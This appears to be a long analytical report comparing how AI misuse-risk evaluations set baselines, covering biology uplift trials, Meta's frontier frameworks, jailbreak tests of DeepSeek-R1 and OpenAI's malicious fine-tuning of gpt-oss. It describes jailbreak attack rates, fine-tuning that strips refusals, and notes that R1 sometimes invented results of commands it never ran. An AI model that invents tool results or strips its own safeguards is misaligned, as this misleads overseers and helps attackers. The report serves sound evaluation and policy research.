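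This result does not necessarily contradict Meta's, because the method is different. RAND's summary of the paper mentions no control group, no comparison with web search and no novices trying to follow the guidance. The models had to meet a standard of correctness, which they could do even if a textbook or search engine would have given people the same instructions. The dialogues therefore have no baseline and provide evidence about absolute risk.

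The study's use of three models allows a rough comparison. If the two closed models gave guidance as good as Llama's, Llama added little capability beyond what closed services offered, although no provider monitored its users. In that case, the same evidence makes the absolute risk look high and the marginal risk look low. However, only ChatGPT-4o could have been part of Meta's baseline, because the version of Claude in the study came out after Llama 3.1.

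Brent and McKelvey could reasonably answer that a baseline is irrelevant when the possible harm is this great. They argue that safety assessments give false reassurance, and a finding of "no more than the internet" would be another example if a determined person with internet access is already dangerous. But testing whether people can turn accurate instructions into laboratory work requires human participants.

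### Two internet-only trials from 2026

Two groups published much more detailed trials in February 2026. Both gave some novices access to leading AI models of 2025 and restricted others to the internet, but their results differed greatly.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, reported a randomised trial in a real laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. They had up to 39 four-hour sessions. The model group could use any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the providers' safety classifiers turned off. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced each one.

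*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices entirely on a computer. They answered difficult biology questions or did coding and design tasks from eight benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants without a scientific background alternated between working with and without models. The other 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, typically did one task each under one condition.

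| | Hong and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Completing three core laboratory tasks | Accuracy on digital tasks |
| With AI models | 5.2% (4 of 77 people) | Over 17% |
| Internet only | 6.6% (5 of 76 people) | About 5% |
| Effect (95% confidence interval) | Risk ratio 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | Odds ratio 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) |

Accuracy was about 5% in the internet-only group and about 17% among model users, or roughly three and a half times as high. Zhang and colleagues describe the model users as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. Model users did better on seven of the eight benchmarks. On a test of practical virology knowledge, for instance, they scored 0.277, compared with 0.051 for the internet-only group and 0.222 for experts without AI.

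The laboratory result is much less certain than the two percentages suggest. Two more successes in the model group would have put it ahead of the internet group. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8% with the internet and 40.4% with models. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other laboratory measures point to a modest benefit. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group (P = 0.059). For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the model group reached the step. A statistical model fitted afterwards to all five tasks estimated that AI access made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62 is consistent with anything from a slight reduction in success to a substantial increase.

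### Why the results differ

Differences between the tasks explain the gap better than differences between the AI models, because participants used models of the same generation, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. In the digital study, participants could copy out a model's answer, and the models often scored higher alone than the novices who used them. Such a test largely measures the accuracy of the model's answers. In the laboratory, novices had to recognise wrong answers, choose reagents and keep cells alive, and a correct written answer helped with only part of that work.

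The novices also struggled to get the right help from models, which often gave them wrong sequences and reagents for the molecular cloning task. Those who used models more did no better at cell culture. Hong and colleagues suggest that benchmarks may overstate how useful models are to untrained people, but that more proficient novices might achieve more than their trial showed.

The internet was a stronger baseline in the laboratory, too. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because a video can demonstrate a technique that text only describes. More than half of the internet-only group succeeded at cell culture, which the researchers had expected to depend on tacit knowledge. This gives some support to Brent and McKelvey's view that people overrate tacit knowledge as a barrier. It also shows that their evidence needs a control group,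 because the web had already lowered much of the barrier for this task.

A similar effect appeared in the digital study's one exception, a long virology task on which the internet-only group scored 0.582 and the model group 0.534. All participants received the key scientific paper at the start. Scale AI, which ran the study with the biosecurity group SecureBio and university researchers, thinks this probably reduced the model's benefit. If so, giving the control group one well-chosen document was enough to remove the uplift. This explanation is tentative because an accidental omission from the participants' instructions and some model refusals also affected the task.

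The digital study is probably the more relevant of the two to Llama 3.1, since Meta's teams also produced written work. Meta found no significant uplift over search in 2024, while Zhang and colleagues found a large uplift with 2025 models. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but better models probably explain part of the difference. A developer who repeated Meta's trial today could well find a significant effect. The developer would then have to ask what existing models add, which Meta could skip because it found no significant uplift.

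The internet-only condition has also become artificial. Hong and colleagues had to use firewalls to block AI chatbots and the AI summaries in search results, and Zhang and colleagues told participants to use a search setting without the summaries. A control group like this represents conditions before generative AI. Comparing against it can measure the effect of AI as a whole, but people deciding whether to publish one more model are doing so when the blocked tools are free to use. Neither trial tested the effect of an open-weight release.

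### The "uniquely enable" test

Meta adopted a different standard on 3 February 2025, when it published its Frontier AI Framework. The document, in which Meta (2025) set out how it would decide whether to develop and release its most advanced models, starts from catastrophic outcomes in cybersecurity and in chemical and biological weapons. For each outcome it describes threat scenarios, such as a small group of low-skill or moderate-skill people succeeding at complex biological work. It then sorts models into three levels:

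| Level | Test | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | The model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk | Stop development |
| High | The model gives significant uplift towards a scenario but does not enable one | Do not release |
| Moderate | The model gives no significant uplift | Release |

An appendix defines the key term. A model uniquely enables a scenario if the scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Written as probabilities, the test requires that

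P(scenario, given everything else that exists) ≈ 0

and that the probability becomes substantial once the model is available. "Everything else" includes search engines, human expertise and every other AI model, open or closed. That is the highest possible baseline, and the test is harder to meet than NTIA's three conditions. A model that made an already possible attack ten times as likely could meet those conditions but would not qualify as Critical.

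The test also depends on the order of releases. If two developers finish equally dangerous models in the same month, the second model no longer uniquely enables the scenario once the first is published. Meta's "net new" criterion has the same effect. It limited consideration to outcomes that nobody could currently bring about with existing tools and resources at the same scale or cost, or with the same kind of attacker. Read literally, this removes an outcome from the framework once another developer's model makes it achievable.

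The Center for AI Policy, in *Meta's Frontier AI Framework*, called the meaning of "uniquely" unclear. It asked whether a model would still count if another model, or a small group of human experts, could do the same. Under the appendix, a model would seem not to count if another model could do the same, because the scenario would occur anyway. Human experts are a more complicated case because many of the scenarios specify the attacker's skill. Even if specialists could carry out a scenario, novices might not be able to do so without the model.

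The group also complained that a model had to have every capability needed for a scenario, so some of the mitigations would not apply to a model that helped with only one important step. That is a fair description of the Critical level. The High level partly covers the gap because it includes models that provide significant uplift on key tasks, and it prevents their release. High is the first level that matters when deciding whether to publish weights.

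For the High risk level, the appendix describes the control group in an uplift study as having only "existing resources, such as textbooks, the internet, and existing AI models". The control groups in Meta's July 2024 trials of Llama 3.1 had no AI models, so those trials would not have matched the definition Meta gave seven months later. Giving the control group existing models makes it harder for a new model to show uplift and so to reach the High level. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the same month as Meta's definition, similarly describes assessing whether a model could "uniquely enable" a threat scenario as one of several emerging approaches.

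### Meta's second version

The successor, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, largely drops the phrase "uniquely enable". A model now reaches the High level if deploying it could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, even if another model could do the same. The phrase remains in one of the two routes to the Critical level, which covers deployments whose risk Meta cannot mitigate. The other route covers models that could substantially contribute to a scenario during continued development.

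Meta also rewrote the "net new" criterion. An outcome now qualifies if people could not bring it about with existing tools and resources "but without access to general-purpose AI". The baseline for deciding which outcomes to consider has therefore moved back to a world without such AI, close to the one that the internet-only control represents. An outcome no longer falls out of scope just because another company's release has made it achievable. Several of the cybersecurity scenarios changed in the same way. In 2025 Meta compared the cost of an automated attack with black-market prices for services, and in the new version it compares that cost with what is feasible without frontier AI.

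Meta also evaluates a "reference class" of comparable models and promises to include the results in its published reports as context for the new model's scores. Tse and colleagues recommend a similar pair of analyses.

The new framework also addresses much of the Center for AI Policy's objection to the Llama 3.1 tests. Meta now typically assigns a risk level based on a version without safety mitigations, and commits to assessing risk "with maximum elicitation in mind". It applied the framework to Muse Spark, launched in April 2026, and tested the model before and after adding safeguards. Fortune (2026) reported the company's account of the evaluation at the launch.

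Meta can now release a model at the High level if it has shown that its mitigations reduce the risk to moderate. In 2025 the heading for that level was "Do not release", although Meta intended to work on mitigations then too. The change is easier to apply to a closed model than to an open-weight one, because outsiders can remove an open-weight model's safeguards. Meta seems to recognise this difference, since it says it would update its risk report if a model moved from a closed deployment to an open release. That would mean comparing the open model with the same model kept closed.

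## DeepSeek-R1 compared with closed American models, early 2025

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, published the weights of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of thought before it answers, and it came close to OpenAI's closed model o1 on mathematics and coding benchmarks. Meta had published its tests of Llama 3.1 on the day it released the model. Clark (2025) told a committee of Congress in *Questions for the Record* that DeepSeek had not disclosed what testing, if any, it did before releasing R1. (Clark co-founded Anthropic, the American company that makes the closed Claude models.) Outsiders therefore made the first assessments, after anyone could already download the model.

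Most of them compared R1 with closed American models, and the press coverage tended to run two questions together:

- Does R1 refuse harmful requests less often than a closed model?
- Does R1 let people do more than they already could?

A model that refuses nothing adds no marginal risk of misuse if its answers are no better than what people can get elsewhere.

### Cisco's jailbreak test

On 31 January 2025, researchers at Cisco, which sells AI security products, and the University of Pennsylvania published a test of R1 and several other models. They drew 50 prompts at random from HarmBench, a public collection of 400 harmful requests, and ran a jailbreaking algorithm on them. The attack success rate was the share of prompts for which the algorithm found a jailbreak. Software detected the refusals, and people helped verify the jailbreaks. The assessment cost less than $50.

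| Model | Weights | Attack success rate | Prompts out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Open | 100% | 50 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Open | 96% | 48 |
| GPT-4o | Closed | 86% (probably) | 43 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Closed | 36% | 18 |
| o1-preview | Closed | 26% | 13 |

Cisco gave the scores in a chart. Futurism reports the figure for Llama, and Capacity's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals* gives those for Claude and o1. The 86% probably belongs to GPT-4o, since a reader's comment under Cisco's post gives it as ChatGPT's score. TechRadar's *DeepSeek ‘incredibly vulnerable’ to attacks, research claims* assigns it to "GPT 1.5 Pro", which is not a real model and seems to combine the names of GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro.

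R1's margin is 74 points over o1-preview and 4 points over Llama. The gap with Llama is two prompts, which chance could easily produce (p ≈ 0.5). Cisco wrote that R1's result contrasted starkly with leading models that showed "at least partial resistance", but Llama resisted just two of the 50 prompts. One reader objected that Llama and GPT-4o "don't fare much better".

Llama 3.1 405B had been available to download for six months when R1 came out, so anyone who wanted a large open model that would comply with harmful requests could already get one. R1 looks exceptional next to o1-preview but not next to Llama. An assessor who wants to know what R1's release added should use Llama as the baseline, because people could already run it without a provider monitoring their use.

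The test also measured only whether a model complied with a request. Fortune (2025) reported that R1 had provided "recipes for chemical concoctions" and cybercrime instructions, which suggests that the answers would work. Cisco did not report checking whether they were correct, or whether a search engine would have given the same information. SecurityWeek notes that HarmBench includes copyright violations as well as chemical weapons and cybercrime. A model that reproduces song lyrics therefore fails in the same way as one that helps with a weapon.

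### DeepSeek's own comparison

DeepSeek published *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* in *Nature* in September 2025. The accompanying safety report also appears in the preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek wrote 20 questions in Chinese for each of 28 types of harm and translated them into English, for a total of 1,120. It asked the models these questions directly, then again combined with jailbreak instructions drawn at random from a set of 2,232. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was safe, unsafe or a refusal.

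| Model | Weights | Unsafe answers to direct questions | Unsafe answers to jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Open | 25.2% | 85.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Open | 17.6% | 36.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Open | 13.8% | 29.7% |
| GPT-4o | Closed | 22.0% | 30.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Closed | 10.7% | 26.2% |
| o1 | Closed | 9.0% | 12.1% |
| R1 with DeepSeek's filter | Offered as a service | 8.5% | 4.3% |

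R1's margin over o1 under jailbreaks is again 74 points. But its margin over Qwen2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, is 56 points, so not all open models do as badly as R1. DeepSeek did not include Llama in its comparison. Its rates are also not directly comparable with Cisco's, because Cisco's algorithm searched for a jailbreak that worked on each prompt, while DeepSeek attached ready-made ones at random. This may be why GPT-4o did so much better in DeepSeek's test.

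For misuse, the right baseline is the most compliant open model of similar ability, because people with bad intentions can choose their model. Qwen's refusals would not have stopped someone who could download Llama instead. A company choosing a model for its customers wants one that refuses harmful requests, so Qwen's better score is a reason for that company to prefer it to R1.

DeepSeek concluded that R1 had "comparable safety performance" to other frontier models on six public benchmarks. R1 averaged 95.0%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 94.6% and o1 93.6%, where a higher score means safer answers. But R1's 95.0% includes the filter that DeepSeek runs on its own service. The filter checks conversations against a list of keywords, sends suspicious ones to DeepSeek-V3 for review and can then withdraw the answer. Without the filter, R1's average falls to 85.9%, below every other model in the comparison,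 and its HarmBench score falls from 89.3% to 35.0%. DeepSeek attributes the poor HarmBench result to questions about intellectual property, such as a request for the lyrics of "What a Wonderful World".

People who download the weights do not get the filter, so DeepSeek's conclusion applies to the model as a service, and the figures without the filter apply to the weights it published. The closed models were tested with their providers' own filters on. That is fair when comparing services, because outsiders cannot turn those filters off.

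Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods, including reinforcement learning (rewarding a model for good answers), may have compromised R1's safety. Cisco's own comparison gives little support for this, since Llama did almost as badly without being a reasoning model, and o1-preview, which is one, did best. DeepSeek-V3 is a better baseline for this question because DeepSeek built V3 and R1 on the same base model and trained them differently afterwards. By DeepSeek's figures, V3 gave unsafe answers to 36.4% of the jailbreak prompts, less than half of R1's rate. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an academic study, also found some evidence that R1 is substantially less safe than V3. It remains unclear whether reinforcement learning weakened refusals that V3 had, or whether DeepSeek gave R1 too little safety training.

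### A different comparator for each headline

Enkrypt AI, which sells AI security products, compared R1 with three closed models in the same week as Cisco. The table combines the ratios in Enkrypt AI's *DeepSeek Safety Report* with one from its press release, which The Manila Times published as *AI Race Between U.S. and China Takes a Dark Turn* (2025).

| Claim about R1 | Ratio | Comparator |
|---|---|---|
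| More likely to create harmful output | 11 times | o1 |
| More vulnerable to generating insecure code | 4 times | o1 |
| More toxic | 4 times | GPT-4o |
| More likely to produce content on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 3.5 times | o1 and Claude 3 Opus |
| More biased | 3 times | Claude 3 Opus |

The model used for comparison changes from row to row, which affects how unusual R1's results seem. R1 produced discriminatory output in 83% of the bias tests, and Enkrypt's headline claim was "3 times more biased". Capacity's *DeepSeek 'highly vulnerable' to generating harmful content, study reveals* reports that Enkrypt found R1's bias similar to that of GPT-4o and o1, so comparing R1 with either of those models would not have produced a headline about bias.

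A large ratio also requires a low baseline. If R1 is 11 times as likely as o1 to produce harmful output, o1's rate cannot be above about 9%, because R1's cannot be above 100%. Dividing the same R1 rate by that of a more compliant model would give a much smaller ratio. Enkrypt did not compare R1 with any open model, so its ratios cannot show whether R1 was worse than what people could already download. A model can also produce more content about weapons without producing content that helps anyone build one.

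### Why refusals matter less once weights are public

The help that a model adds to misuse depends roughly on two things:

added help ≈ p × v

Refusal tests measure how likely a model is to answer a harmful request. The provider of a closed model can keep that likelihood low and can lower it further when somebody finds a new jailbreak. With an open-weight model, fine-tuning can bring it close to 100%, whatever it was at release. The risk then depends on how much the answers add to what the person could get elsewhere, which none of the refusal tests measured.

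In a hypothetical example, model A answers 10% of harmful requests and each answer gives 6 units of help, while model B answers all of them and each answer gives 1 unit. As released, A gives an average of 0.6 units per request and B gives 1, so a refusal test correctly ranks B as worse. If someone removes the refusals, A gives 6 units per request and B still gives 1, so a developer who relied on the refusal test would have released the more dangerous model.

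p is more informative for closed models. Cisco's 26% for o1-preview is evidence of how much of that model's ability attackers could reach through the service, which an assessor needs to know when using o1-preview as a baseline. R1's 100% is mostly evidence of how much work DeepSeek saved attackers, and that may not have been much, since Cisco needed less than $50 to get past the refusals of several models.

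Refusals still provide some protection. R1 has 671 billion parameters, so fine-tuning it takes computing power and skill that many people lack, and someone acting on impulse may give up after a refusal. But this protection lasts only until a more skilled group publishes a modified copy. DeepSeek also released distilled versions of R1 (smaller models trained on its outputs) with between 1.5 billion and 70 billion parameters, and the smaller ones are much easier to modify and run.

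### METR's tests of capability

METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (March 2025) provides the most detailed evidence about what R1 could do. METR is a research organisation that tests how well AI systems carry out long tasks on their own, and DeepSeek had no part in the evaluation. METR tested R1 on 76 tasks, many of them involving cyberattacks, software engineering, AI research or the skills a model would need to copy itself to other computers. It estimated how long the tasks take people mostly by timing human experts, who needed between 5 minutes and 8 hours. METR then fitted a curve relating task length to R1's chance of success, and used it to find the length at which that chance was 50%.

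For R1 that length was about 35 minutes, compared with about 33 minutes for DeepSeek-V3, which was already available for download. R1 did slightly better than o1-preview, which OpenAI had released in September 2024, and much worse than the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. METR found no significant evidence of autonomous capabilities beyond those of existing models.

METR found that on six harder AI research tasks, R1 with 16 hours did about as well as o1 with one hour. R1 ranked at the 28th percentile of human experts when both had 16 hours. METR thought this performance was probably not enough to speed up AI progress significantly.

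Changing the baseline would not have altered METR's main conclusion. R1 was well behind the best closed model and only two minutes ahead of the best open model in the evaluation, DeepSeek-V3. METR had judged V3 to be level with the older version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025), so R1's small lead was not due to a weak predecessor. These findings concern autonomous work on a computer, and the evaluation had no biology tasks.

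Elicitation is a bigger concern than the baseline. METR described its elicitation effort as only moderate. R1 did not natively support function calling, the standard way for a model to use tools, and it sometimes invented the results of commands it had never run. The testers noticeably improved its performance on practice tasks in less than a week, and they speculated that basic further training for this kind of work could make R1 significantly more capable. Anyone with the weights can attempt that training, so the 35 minutes is better read as a lower bound on what the release made possible.

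METR also found R1 to be 5 to 28 times cheaper than comparable closed models, depending on the hosting company. Score comparisons omit price, yet a cheaper model of the same ability can increase the risk from attacks that were already possible but too expensive to repeat thousands of times. Meta's "net new" criterion of February 2025 took cost into account.

The evaluation also provides a figure for NTIA's "policymaking runway". METR judged the best open-weight models to be on par with the best models from seven months earlier, a gap near the short end of the range that commenters had given NTIA. Clark told Congress that R1 had temporarily cut the American lead over Chinese developers from 18 months to 6, but he was comparing countries rather than types of release.

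### Anthropic's biology questions

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, discussed R1 in February 2025 with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology. He described tests of whether a model can generate information about biological weapons that people can't find on Google or can't easily find in textbooks. He said R1 did "the worst of basically any model we'd ever tested" because it had no blocks against generating such information. That result is about refusals, although the tests have an internet-only baseline and sound like tests of uplift. He didn't give scores or the number of questions.

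Amodei added that he did not think current models were "literally dangerous in this way", although models might be later that year or the next. The two statements are consistent, since R1 would answer anything but its answers were not yet good enough to matter much. Readers who saw only the first statement would have found the release much more alarming.

In September, Clark more clearly separated the R1 models' capabilities from their compliance with harmful requests. He wrote that Anthropic's evaluations found no capabilities "that would create materially new national security risks", but that the models often complied with harmful requests. His example used R1-0528, a May 2025 update with biology results comparable to the original's. Anthropic asked it 24 expert-level biological weapons questions that specialists had rated as concerning.

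| Model | Refused | Did not refuse |
|---|---|---|
| R1-0528 | 4 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
| Two Claude 4 models | 13 and 12 of 24 | 11 and 12 of 24 |

By Anthropic's own count, models like Claude refused about half of such requests, though the member of Congress who had put the question to Clark assumed that they "consistently refuse" them. R1-0528 was clearly more willing to answer, but the counts don't show which models' answers would have been more useful. Clark reported that R1-0528 lagged about six months behind the American frontier in most areas that Anthropic assessed.

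He still considered the missing refusals a risk, arguing that uninhibited models could help attackers with work that a properly safeguarded model would decline. This argument is plausible for attackers who would otherwise depend on a closed service, but weaker for those who could have used Llama 3.1, which Anthropic's published figures leave out. Anthropic also competes with DeepSeek, and Amodei and Clark both used R1 to argue for tighter controls on exports of AI chips to China. These interests are a reason to want the full results, though Clark's finding of no materially new capability did little to help Anthropic commercially.

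Amodei called the availability of open weights "mostly" a red herring and said a model that is not very powerful is no concern, whether or not its developer releases it. He was judging R1 by its absolute capability, and by that standard its refusal rate matters little.

### Deploying R1 as released

Refusal tests are much more useful to a business that wants to build a product on R1, because it will run the model more or less as DeepSeek published it and its customers can't fine-tune it. The business's alternatives are the models in Cisco's table, so the closed ones are a sensible baseline too. Cisco showed that an inexpensive automated attack could get R1 to comply with all 50 harmful requests, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview resisted most of them. Cisco vice-president DJ Sampath told Wired, as quoted by Futurism, that jailbreaks become "a big deal" when companies put such models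 into important, complex systems.

Cisco advised companies to add third-party safeguards, a kind of product it sells, but DeepSeek's figures support the advice. The filter cut the rate of unsafe answers to jailbreak prompts from 85.9% to 4.3%, and DeepSeek recommended that developers build something similar. The filter also raised R1's refusal rate on the direct test questions from 5.6% to 27.3%. Those questions were all about sensitive subjects, so the figures don't measure how often ordinary customers would be refused.

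The need for a filter also depends on who will use the product. Without a jailbreak, R1 gave unsafe answers to 25.2% of direct questions and GPT-4o to 22.0%. The gap was large only under jailbreak attacks, which should be expected on a public chatbot but may be rare on a tool for a few trusted employees.

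## gpt-oss compared with OpenAI's closed model o3, August 2025

OpenAI published the weights of two reasoning models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on 5 August 2025. The larger one has about 117 billion parameters, which OpenAI compressed so that the model fits on a single graphics processor with 80 GB of memory. That makes it much easier to run than Llama 3.1 405B or the full DeepSeek-R1. In OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company asks two questions about the larger model:

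- Could attackers fine-tune it to reach High capability in biology and chemistry, or in cybersecurity?
- Would releasing it significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models?

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for tracking severe risks, a model reaches the High level in biology if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual" help that enables them to create known biological threats. This threshold mainly concerns absolute risk, though "counterfactual" implies that help a novice could get anyway does not count. OpenAI assessed whether gpt-oss could reach High largely by comparing it with o3, a closed reasoning model that it had already judged to be below High.

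OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either field, even after fine-tuning. Wallace and colleagues, who did the fine-tuning, present their results as evidence for such a decision, not as a final determination of the risk. They left out AI self-improvement, the framework's remaining category, because they thought gpt-oss was far from High there and would remain so after a little more training.

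### The attacker OpenAI simulated

Wallace and colleagues criticise earlier assessments of open models, including Meta's for Llama 3, for studying the models as released, even though attackers can change them. In their alternative, malicious fine-tuning (MFT), the developer takes the attacker's role before release and tries to make the model as dangerous as possible.

OpenAI assumed an attacker who understands machine learning, can collect data on harmful tasks and can spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing, but cannot train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. The last assumption makes sense for a release decision, because a group that could train an equivalent model would gain little from downloading gpt-oss.

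However, the line between the two kinds of attacker depends more on expertise than on money. OpenAI used 2.1 million processor-hours to train gpt-oss-120b, which would cost $4.2 million at an illustrative rental price of $2 an hour. That figure excludes failed experiments, data and salaries, but an attacker with the assumed seven-figure budget might be able to pay for the final training run and still not know how to do it.

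MFT has two parts:

- **Anti-refusal training** rewards the model for complying with unsafe requests. It brought refusals close to zero without reducing the model's scores on general science questions.
- **Domain-specific training** gives the model further practice in biology or cybersecurity, with tools such as a web browser.

The researchers used OpenAI's own system for training reasoning models, which few attackers could match. They have not released the modified models and describe the training only at a high level.

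The result is still an estimate of the worst case and could be too low. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data were fairly small and their tools simple. They also did not put back the hazardous biology material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data, and doing so might have improved the model further.

OpenAI's closed model o4-mini performs about as well as gpt-oss on general benchmarks, but OpenAI had not cut back o4-mini's biology data as it had for gpt-oss. If the cut had hurt gpt-oss, o4-mini should have done better in biology once both models had stopped refusing, yet it did not. This is indirect evidence that an attacker might gain little by restoring the missing data. It also suggests that the filter provided little protection.

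### Why OpenAI chose o3

To show that a model is below a threshold by comparing it with another model, an assessor needs one that is also below the threshold, and preferably not far below. If o3 really was below High, scoring below it would show that gpt-oss was too. OpenAI could also have compared gpt-oss with ChatGPT Agent, which it released in July 2025 and treated as High in biology, but a model can be weaker than ChatGPT Agent and still be High.

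For the biology tests, OpenAI used the helpful-only version of o3 described earlier to approximate the most an attacker could extract from a closed model. OpenAI thus used o3 both to mark a level of capability below High and to represent what people could already get from closed models. Removing the refusals makes sense for marking a capability level, because High is defined by capability. But it makes o3 less suitable for representing what people could already get, since the public only has access to the version that refuses.

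o3 was also the only closed model in the comparison. OpenAI could train the refusals out of its own model, but it could not do that to Anthropic's or Google's, so one company's product had to represent the whole closed frontier.

### Biology results

The internal biology tests all consisted of written questions. Tacit Knowledge is a multiple-choice test of practical know-how that is hard to find in print. Gryphon Free Response has long-answer questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. ProtocolQA tests whether the model can find mistakes in published laboratory procedures. TroubleshootingBench does the same with procedures that experts wrote from their own work and that are not available online.

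The table gives the scores that Wallace and colleagues plot for the main versions, as percentages. It also includes one expert score for each test.

| Test | gpt-oss as released | Refusals removed, browsing added | Full biology MFT | Helpful-only o3 | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | 68.0 | 75.4 | 75.7 | 76.9 | 63 |
| Gryphon Free Response | 0.0 | 66.9 | 71.5 | 72.0 | about 20 |
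| ProtocolQA | 26.5 | 25.6 | 28.2 | 39.2 | 54 |
| TroubleshootingBench | 23.0 | 24.6 | 25.7 | 32.2 | 36.4 |

Wallace and colleagues write that fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on Tacit Knowledge and did worse on the other three tests. However, o3 seems slightly ahead on Tacit Knowledge too in the plotted scores, and OpenAI also states in the model card that o3 did best. The discrepancy hardly matters, because some of the confidence intervals are several points wide. The two models are effectively tied on Tacit Knowledge and Gryphon Free Response, while o3 leads by 11.0 and 6.5 points on the two tests of laboratory procedures.

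Most of the improvement came from the cheaper changes. Removing refusals alone raised the Gryphon score from 0 to 62.5, because the released model had declined to answer. Browsing then raised the Tacit Knowledge score from 67.0 to 75.4, and extra biology training added only 0.3 points. An attacker with far less than a seven-figure budget could probably achieve most of the improvement OpenAI measured in its worst case.

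The biology training improved the model less where it was weakest. OpenAI had added practice material on finding errors in procedures, but the final model scored only 1.7 points higher on ProtocolQA than the released model. Taking the most common answer from several copies of the model did not help on Tacit Knowledge, the only test for which the researchers show results with this method.

SecureBio ran separate tests in which the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 on average.

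### Cybersecurity results

OpenAI tested hacking ability in two ways. In capture-the-flag challenges, the model has to break into a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden piece of text. In a cyber range, it has to attack a small simulated network in several linked steps. OpenAI trained gpt-oss on 264 of the easier capture-the-flag challenges and kept the professional-level ones for the final test.

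o3 was the paper's sole baseline here, and OpenAI used the public version because it refused only 0.7% of the time. It matched or beat every version of gpt-oss. On the professional challenges the fine-tuned model came within 3 percentage points of o3, but its improvement over the original gpt-oss was within the margin of error.

Every model scored 0% on the five cyber ranges without hints. Wallace and colleagues imply that there were some successes with hints, but OpenAI writes in the model card that no model solved any scenario "unaided or with hints".

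Fine-tuning did so little because removing refusals and adding browsing, which helped in biology, could barely help in these tests. The original gpt-oss never refused. Even after training with a browser, the model did not try to browse in 74% of cases, and it found something useful by browsing in only 4%. Most failures were general ones, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up too early on a promising approach. OpenAI had already trained the model extensively for this kind of work.

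The researchers also tried other ways of getting more out of the model, and none improved its score by more than four percentage points. An attacker can simply try again, though, so they estimated how many attempts would be needed. They fitted this curve to the professional challenges:

share solved within k attempts = 100 × (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α))

Here p is the chance of success on a single attempt, and α accounts for the tendency of repeated attempts to fail in the same way. If attempts were independent, α would be 1. The fitted curve reaches 75% at 367 attempts. Wallace and colleagues think this many attempts might be practical for a well-resourced group searching public code for flaws, but would deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

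The conclusion that gpt-oss was below High in cybersecurity does not depend much on the comparison with o3. Wallace and colleagues expected a professional to solve all the cyber ranges, so a score of zero is direct evidence that the model lacked important skills. But a range that no model can solve cannot show which model is better.

The paper examines whether gpt-oss advances the frontier in both biology and cybersecurity, but in cybersecurity it compares gpt-oss only with o3 and gives no results for other open models. This comparison can show that gpt-oss was no better at hacking than a leading closed model, but not whether it was better than the models people could already download.

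### Is a model below o3 also below High?

In biology the comparison with o3 matters much more. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Fine-tuned gpt-oss is no more capable than o3.
2. o3 is below High.
3. Therefore fine-tuned gpt-oss is below High.

The logic is valid if capability can be measured on a single scale. With several tests, gpt-oss would need to be no better than o3 on each of them, and its claimed one-point lead on Tacit Knowledge would be an exception. Both models score above the 80th-percentile expert's 63% and below the 80% scored by the experts' consensus answers. The exception is therefore harmless, because the lead would not put gpt-oss above an expert score that o3 had missed.

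Premise 1 is reasonably well supported. OpenAI gave gpt-oss extra biology training and did not give o3 any, so the comparison favours gpt-oss, yet gpt-oss still did not outperform o3. A later attacker may find a better method, but would have to close a large gap on ProtocolQA, where OpenAI's targeted training barely helped. gpt-oss could also differ from o3 in ways that the scores do not capture. Wallace and colleagues mention ease of fine-tuning and how often a model makes things up. Easier fine-tuning would make gpt-oss more dangerous, while frequent invention would make it less useful to a novice who cannot spot the errors.

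Premise 2 is weaker. METR reviewed OpenAI's method before the gpt-oss release, and its account of that review, published in October (METR, 2025), describes o3 as close to the High threshold. In OpenAI's earlier testing, o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all but ProtocolQA. o3 also fell short of the baseline on TroubleshootingBench, which OpenAI added later. So o3 was below High by an unknown and possibly small margin, and a model that nearly matches it cannot be far below the threshold either.

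OpenAI's treatment of ChatGPT Agent as High shows that it thought its models were near the High threshold by July 2025. This does not contradict its rating of o3, which is a different model, but a small error in placing the threshold could put o3 on the wrong side of it.

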